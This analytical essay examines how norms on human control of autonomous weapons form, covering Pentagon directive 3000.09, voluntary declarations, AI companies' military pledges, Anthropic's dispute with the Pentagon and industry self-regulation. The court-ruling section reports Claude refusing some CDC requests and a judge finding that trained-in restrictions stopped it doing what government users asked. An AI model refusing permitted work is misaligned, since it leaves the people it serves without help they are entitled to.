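Diplomats in Geneva have treated the required degree of human control as a question they will settle in a text. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, the international relations scholars Bode and Huelss (2022) suggest that armed forces may settle it first, because norms also arise from practices, or "patterned ways of doing things". Engineers build a weapon so that its crew has a certain role, the military trains crews for that role, and after some years everyone involved regards the role as normal. No government has to propose a rule or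 vote for one. Bode and Huelss call such norms "non-deliberative" and expect them to take hold while negotiators are still arguing about definitions.

Bode and Huelss use the armed drone as a precedent for autonomous weapons. No treaty bans armed drones, and their lawfulness depends on how armies use them. In the 2000s and 2010s, a few governments repeatedly used them to kill suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, and justified this by interpreting the right to self-defence more broadly. Bode and Huelss conclude that access to the technology made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states, and that governments now agree less about what the law on the use of force means.

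Air defence illustrates how this might work with autonomy. The US Navy put the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles close to a ship, into service in 1980. Patriot batteries do a similar job on land at longer range. The radar tracks each object in the sky, and software classifies it by its speed, path and reply, if any, to a coded radio signal, then ranks the threats. The crew must approve each launch in one mode, while in the automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. Designers included the automatic mode because a salvo of missiles can arrive too fast for people to deal with them one at a time.

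The crew's job therefore changes from choosing targets to supervising a machine that chooses them, and they have only seconds to object. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified each aircraft as a missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. The armed forces kept the weapon and worked on identification and training. No government seriously proposed giving it up, because the alternative was letting missiles through.

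The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, exempted this kind of system from the special approval that others need. A supervised weapon could select and attack targets by itself to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, so long as it did not select people. The 2023 version, U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, though the compromise began as a way to save ships' crews. The campaign accepts that systems for shooting down missiles can be lawful, a question that thirty years of use had settled before anyone raised it in Geneva.

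Decades of air defence have arguably produced something closer to a permission than a norm. For Finnemore and Sikkink, breaking a norm brings disapproval, and other states would not disapprove of a navy that insisted on human approval for every shot. The permission still matters in a negotiation, because a treaty that withdrew it would have to overcome opposition from every navy that relies on it. The same history also suggests that practice can preserve a limit, because the exemption has never covered weapons that select people. Several of the reports from Libya and Ukraine, however, describe such weapons in use, if they are true.

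### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 is also the source of the main rival standard to the campaign's norm of meaningful human control. Since 2012 it has required that weapons let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of War's summary of the revision.

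The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. A former official whose office rewrote the policy stresses in War on the Rocks that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve any weapon the directive does not exempt, once before development and again before use. They check, among other things, that it works reliably in realistic conditions and complies with the laws of war. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts thought the 2023 version helped developers, because it explained how to win approval and added no major new limits.

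The key word is "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every situation. That is a fair point. An officer planning to attack a bridge next week has days to think about it, but a Patriot crew under missile attack does not.

The directive's choice of "judgment" over "control" matters at least as much. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of front, concludes that no civilians remain there, and releases a weapon that will attack any armoured vehicle it finds over the next six hours. She has exercised judgment, but she has no control over the weapon after launch, and if a bus full of evacuees enters the area in the fourth hour, her judgment will be out of date. This attack might well be illegal under the campaign's norm, but the directive could allow it,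 depending on what the reviewers thought appropriate. The Pentagon does not publish the reviewers' conclusions, and in 2023 a spokesperson told the website DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)).

Other militaries have adopted similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several versions. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy asks for "appropriate human oversight", and elsewhere for "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", which combines the campaign's "control" with the Pentagon's "appropriate". The draft in Geneva made much the same compromise. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* counts over 70 states that in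 March 2026 supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as if the two were interchangeable. States counted together in this way may therefore agree on the wording without agreeing on the six-hour weapon.

In 2026 the American government began to loosen its own standard. A Pentagon memo in January prioritized faster AI adoption and "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within ninety days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In mid-August Small Wars Journal still described the 2023 version as the governing policy.

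Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved partly in the other direction. It finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition and that the committee tried to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to intervene or stop a weapon, and weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The military would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

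Pentagon spending on autonomous weapons has grown faster than the rules for them have developed. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The names overstate the autonomy a little, because the command's mission covers uncrewed weapons in general, many of which will have remote pilots. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to a government audit reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles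 to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it. Governments that do so agree to keep military AI within a responsible chain of command, to train the people who use it and to test it properly. The declaration covers everything from logistics software to missiles, but it bans nothing and is not legally binding. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

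The launch took place at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. The REAIM summits are a separate series and produce their own voluntary texts. According to GIGA, 57 countries endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague, which affirms that people must remain responsible for decisions made with the help of AI. The United States and China both endorsed it. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not.

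These figures come close to a third of all states, and they include critical adopters that the campaign never won over, most importantly the United States. Early on, the rival norm therefore looked more likely to cascade, and it required very little of states. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. As it opened, Stop Killer Robots (2026) predicted that it would produce only "unenforceable guidelines" and complained that neither earlier text had called for new law. The outcome was even worse for the organisers, as only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

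The fall from 61 to 35 weakens a common argument for voluntary norms, that major powers will accept a modest standard if nobody tries to force a strict one on them. The United States accepted such a standard while its administration favoured it. The change of president probably explains its absence in 2026 better than anything in the text does.

### Changed words or changed weapons

On one reading of this record, the campaign has changed only what governments say. The timing of the American phrase supports this, since the directive is dated 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* and five months before the campaign's public launch, and officials must have drafted it earlier. Since then the campaign's language has spread through speeches, doctrine and UN drafts, while spending on autonomy has risen and systems already considered acceptable have stayed in service.

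The other reading is based on the fact that governments feel obliged to affirm human control at all. They rarely boast that their machines decide whom to kill. Ukraine is fighting for survival against a larger army and could plead necessity, yet its official position is that it fields no such weapons. In June 2026, as the Pentagon was hurrying to adopt AI, a defence official assured reporters that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such requirement. Finnemore and Sikkink treated American excuses for keeping mines in Korea as evidence of a norm, and by that standard there is a norm here too.

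The second reading seems right to that extent, but it is less clear how much credit the campaign deserves, because officers have their own reasons for wanting control over weapons. A drone that attacks the wrong trench can kill their own soldiers, as Patriot missiles killed friendly forces in 2003. Affirming control is also not the same as changing conduct, although it may lead to that. American landmine policy shifted over many years partly because officials had to keep defending what they had said. Senators who write an official slogan into a bill, along with a duty to keep records, may be starting something similar.

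On the available evidence, the norm on human control fails the fourth test, because no state is publicly known to have given up or redesigned a weapon because of it. The closest case is the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon. Its American manufacturer, Textron, announced the end of production in 2016, blaming falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to get approved. But this was due to the stigma on cluster munitions and had little to do with the weapon's ability to find its own targets. No known decision resembles the American one in 1995 to cancel the laser programme shortly before the ban.

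The evidence is thin, however, and some of it is secret. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. Program managers may have shown restraint by not proposing autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have been wide enough to let everything through. Later review files would help to settle the question, particularly if they explain why officials rejected a design or added a human approval step. If the officials worried about allies, public opinion or the talks in Geneva, the norm had some effect. If they worried about shooting down friendly aircraft, they would have made the same decision without the campaign.

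Ukraine could provide a harder test, because following the norm there can mean giving up strikes. Requiring human approval makes little difference while the radio works, but when jamming cuts the link, a commander whose drones can search for targets by themselves loses strikes by keeping that function off. Records showing that Ukrainian units had the function and kept it off on orders that referred to the government's public position would be strong evidence for the second reading. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true and other units did the same, the official position describes what Kyiv wants foreigners to believe about its drones, and the first reading is closer to the truth.

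## AI companies and autonomous weapons: pledges, reversals and the Pentagon dispute

A norm against autonomous weapons could also spread among companies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so if they all refused to supply models for such weapons, they would limit what armies could build, regardless of what diplomats agreed in Geneva. For a few years, a shared refusal seemed possible. Four AI companies each signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but by 2026 only Anthropic was willing to lose its contract over autonomous weapons, and the US government had blacklisted it.

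### Letters and pledges

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to support its new campaign. He suggested that his profession first adopt a code of its own, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he thought any normal person would agree. Colleagues would have enforced such a code, much as doctors enforce theirs, but the researchers' first big effort was an appeal to governments.

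The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on 28 July 2015. The letter warned of a "military AI arms race" and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) reported that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. Russell later counted 4,667, including almost the entire leadership of the field, plus nearly 27,000 other people.

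Russell hoped to repeat the success of the American biologists and chemists who warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass killing. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, renounced the weapons in 1969. AI researchers were in a weaker position because they could not easily withhold their work from armies. As Sauer pointed out, university laboratories and companies were already developing autonomous robots for commercial reasons, and much of the same hardware and software could be used in weapons.

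The letter also placed no demands on its signatories. A few executives did make promises about their own companies. At the 2016 World Economic Forum, Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to leave decisions about killing to machines and pledged that his company would never allow it, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute turned this kind of promise into a collective pledge. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 160 companies and other organisations and 2,400 individuals signed at the launch. The pledge was a norm for companies because it described how they should behave whether or not governments passed a law.

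Most of the organisations that signed were small or had no prospect of a weapons contract. The most important was the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Its owner, Google, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which sold computing services to the US military. Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet, but Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, signed as an individual.

### Google and Project Maven

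Google's staff had meanwhile forced the company to adopt a rule of its own. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video, because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles for a person to examine. The contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018, from colleagues or the press.

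More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that the company should not be in the business of war. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. The campaign supported the protest through a letter that its member ICRAC organised among academics. Google replied that the software was for non-offensive purposes, but on 1 June it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

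A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Maven helped people find things in video and attacked nothing, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The employees were therefore asking for more than the campaign was, and for a time they got it. Google gave up revenue and the prospect of larger contracts, which makes this the clearest case of a company changing its conduct under pressure. Google's decision made little difference to the Pentagon, which found other suppliers and kept Maven going. Google's largest competitors, Microsoft and Amazon, did not follow it and publicly defended selling technology to the military.

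### The retreat

Companies began to relax their rules in 2024.

| Date | What changed | Main public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses but still prohibited using its tools to develop weapons | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cybersecurity |
| November 2024 | Meta let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | Keeping the United States ahead of China |
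| December 2024 | OpenAI agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones | Protecting American troops |
| February 2025 | Google deleted its list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Adopting advanced AI faster |

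None of these companies justified its change by citing a rival's actions. Google came closest, but the competition it described was mainly between countries. The order of events could fit a cascade in reverse, in which each retreat made the next less embarrassing, or several companies responding separately to the war in Ukraine, rivalry with China and the prospect of large military contracts. General-purpose models had also made a blanket ban harder to defend, since a model that summarises reports for a hospital can do the same for an army.

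Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the 2018 pledge and was one of the two executives who announced Google's new principles in 2025. He did not strictly break the pledge, because it covered only lethal autonomous weapons and the new principles did not commit Google to making any. But Google's staff could no longer hold the company to a public rule against weapons, because it no longer had one.

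### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had never objected to military work as such. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the company's history with the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

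For some time the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's restrictions, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform for military staff, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to Anthropic's rivals.

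Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's limits on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He presented both limits as advice from people who knew how the models failed, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

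Anthropic's argument against autonomous weapons is narrower than the campaign's. Its stated objection in the negotiations was mainly that Claude was not reliable enough for them, which would no longer apply once Claude improved enough. Rosert and Sauer saw the same weakness in arguments that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Amodei did take a more principled line in an essay that January, calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

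The Pentagon argued chiefly that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Michael also raised a practical objection, saying that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officers could telephone the company for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because officers would not have time to call a vendor during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said publicly that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), a fellow of the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes its case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a supplier of essential software creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful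 uses.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said his many other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's contractors. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

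Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label normally goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments.

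The formal paperwork certifying the company as a threat to national security followed on 3 March. Yet the next day Michael emailed Amodei with comments on a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the wider ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government answered that Anthropic's valuation had risen since then. Lin attributed the increase to her order suspending the ban.

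### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and he presented the agreement as respecting them. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon could use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. A few days later, after criticism, the two sides added stronger wording on surveillance.

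The clause on weapons forbids less than it seems to. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so Pentagon policy may require human control in only a few cases. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, as Trump ordered it to do in June. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the policy changed.

OpenAI's better argument was that it would run its models only on cloud servers, with its own safety software and security-cleared employees involved, so nobody could install one inside a drone. That is a real obstacle to building a weapon that has to work when the enemy jams its radio link, and Anthropic's written limits offered nothing similar. It does less to prevent a model on a distant server from picking targets and sending them to weapons. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but the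 published wording partly supports his view.

xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses in classified work a few days before the deadline, despite Musk's signature on the 2018 pledge. Google reportedly accepted similar terms for classified work in April. Its agreement is said to have described autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as outside the intended use, while giving Google no veto over lawful operations. All three companies thus accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI and Google could still say that they opposed unsupervised weapons, and this made their terms a rival norm of much the same kind as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

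Employees at these companies were more willing to support Anthropic than their employers. In February, several hundred people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to hold the same two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 AI workers argued in a brief that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

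### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The case in San Francisco concerned a defence procurement law, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company. The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lin suspended the government's actions in the San Francisco case on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. MeriTalk reported that month that Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon and military contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon projects, but contractors could use it on other work and other agencies could go on buying it.

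Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation arbitrary. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

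On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Katsas rejected the free speech claim as well. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for the company's opinions on regulating AI.

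The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The law before Katsas covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, so it is easier to apply to an American company that openly limits what its product does.

The judges also interpreted similar events differently. Lin discussed a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the operation abroad, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas has a point that a model trained to follow its maker's values may refuse an order at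 a bad moment. But this is true to some degree of every company's model, and the Pentagon kept buying the others.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Newsday, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

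Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's contract. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed this. The courts are deciding whether the government may do more to a company that refuses than take its business elsewhere. A final victory for the Pentagon would mean much worse consequences for the next company that refuses, which is partly why trade associations representing many technology companies sided with Anthropic. CCIA, one of these associations, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain of what could get them excluded. The associations were defending their members' legal position, not a norm on autonomous weapons.

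### Why nobody else refused

The government's power to punish companies cannot fully explain why some accepted the Pentagon's terms. xAI had reportedly accepted them before the designation, and OpenAI agreed on the day it was announced, so neither had seen how much harm the punishment would do. The threat was public by then and may have influenced OpenAI, but it did not make Anthropic give in. The government had less leverage over Anthropic than it appeared to, because a company risks less by refusing when the government badly wants its product than when it is easy to replace. In April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

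The availability of substitutes probably mattered more. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other vendors, and each of them could expect that refusing would pass the work to a competitor. In Granovetter's threshold model, a small change in one company's threshold can stop a cascade in so small a group. Suppose that one of four companies will refuse alone, the second if one other has refused, the third if two have and the fourth if three have. All four end up refusing. If the second company instead needs two others to go first, only the first refuses. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI then reached an agreement that did not secure them in the same way. One would expect this from a company in the second position, but also from one that wanted the contract and some credit with its staff, and outsiders cannot tell which it was.

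Employees had been the main source of pressure since 2018. At Google that year, a large and well-organised group of them objected to a small contract that the company could easily do without. By 2026 military work was part of every large AI company's strategy, and Google had already removed the principle that its staff could have cited. Employees seem to have won some better wording from OpenAI, but this time they did not stop a contract. Public opinion helped little, because the customer that mattered was the Pentagon, and its leaders wanted the opposite.

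On this record, companies did not come close to a cascade. The 2018 pledge attracted many signatories but few critical adopters, and in 2026 only one of the four main suppliers held out, short of the rough minimum of one-third for a cascade. Explicit rules against military work became rarer after 2024. Peer influence, where it is visible at all, worked against the norm, since Hegseth cited the other vendors' compliance as a reason for Anthropic to comply too.

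The norm does better when measured by changed conduct. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 each gave up something of value, which no government is publicly known to have done for the norm on human control. The Pentagon did not have to go without the technology in either case. When a single supplier refuses, the military loses that supplier's product and perhaps some time. Anthropic's refusal will restrain the Pentagon only as long as Claude can do something the Pentagon needs that competing models cannot.

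## Self-regulation by nuclear operators and chemical makers

AI companies selling to the Pentagon had little reason to hold one another to a common limit, because each could expect a competitor to take any contract it refused. Nuclear operators and chemical makers had more reason to. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the chemical leak at Bhopal in 1984, executives in these industries concluded that one company's failure could badly damage the others, and they adopted common safety rules. The nuclear operators' rules seem to have worked. The chemical makers' rules did little to cut pollution, although they may have prevented some accidents.

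### Inspectors from other power plants

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. In December, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that they fund. Its board consists mainly of their chief executives.

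The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about twenty people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write its report. It reviewed maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

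INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives, 26 of them at the time, in a private room and showed them the grades of all 66 sites. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

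INPO normally shows its assessments only to chief executives and site managers. This probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also means that the public cannot compare plants and researchers cannot check whether those with poor grades improve.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and private criticism by peers rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. This understates the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that inspects reactors and can close them. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown.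 Chief executives discussing a bad grade know that the NRC could step in, even if nobody mentions it.

Insurance rates also help hold operators to account, according to James Ellis, a former head of INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Federal law requires operators to carry insurance, so INPO membership is not entirely voluntary in practice.

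### Why operators cared about each other's accidents

INPO's founding chairman said that after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 study of shared reputations, uses his remark to explain why competitors regulate themselves. People who cannot tell a well-run plant from a badly run one will judge all plants by the worst. After the accident, electric utilities' shares fell as a group, and the government did not approve another new reactor for about three decades. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan similarly led Germany to speed up the closure of its reactors.

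The Price-Anderson Act also requires every American reactor operator to share the costs of an accident if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. A utility in Georgia could therefore have to pay for a mistake in Ohio, however well it ran its own plant.

The utilities also risked little by cooperating. Most were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could help another utility run its reactor better without losing customers. Safer operation saved them money too, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown now costs about $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place, whom Camacho interviewed.

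### How much safer reactors became

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. Camacho also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These figures measure reliability, which usually goes with good management but is not the same as a low risk of meltdown.

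INPO probably made reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this could partly be luck. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and there are no non-members to compare because every utility joined. Even Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit.

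It is unclear whether newcomers will follow the norm. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, told Camacho that it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have no fleet to lose if another company has an accident. The NRC also plans to reduce inspections, partly because the industry's safety culture is so strong. If NRC oversight is part of what keeps that culture strong, fewer inspections could weaken it.

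### Responsible Care

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Canadian chemical makers launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and American companies ratified their own version in October 1989. Their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership.

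Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but not specific results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members, but it had not expelled any for breaking the rules by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

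King and Lenox tested two predictions. One was that embarrassment in front of peers, new values and shared expertise would improve members' conduct even without penalties. The other was that some companies would join for the reputation and then make less effort, because outsiders could no longer easily tell them from the rest.

They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions, E, and this expected level, E*:

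relative emissions = E − E*

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than others of its size and type. King and Lenox averaged these scores for each company and compared how fast members and non-members improved after 1990.

Members started out dirtier than similar companies and, in the simpler comparisons, improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that members did not improve faster, but only weak evidence that they improved more slowly.

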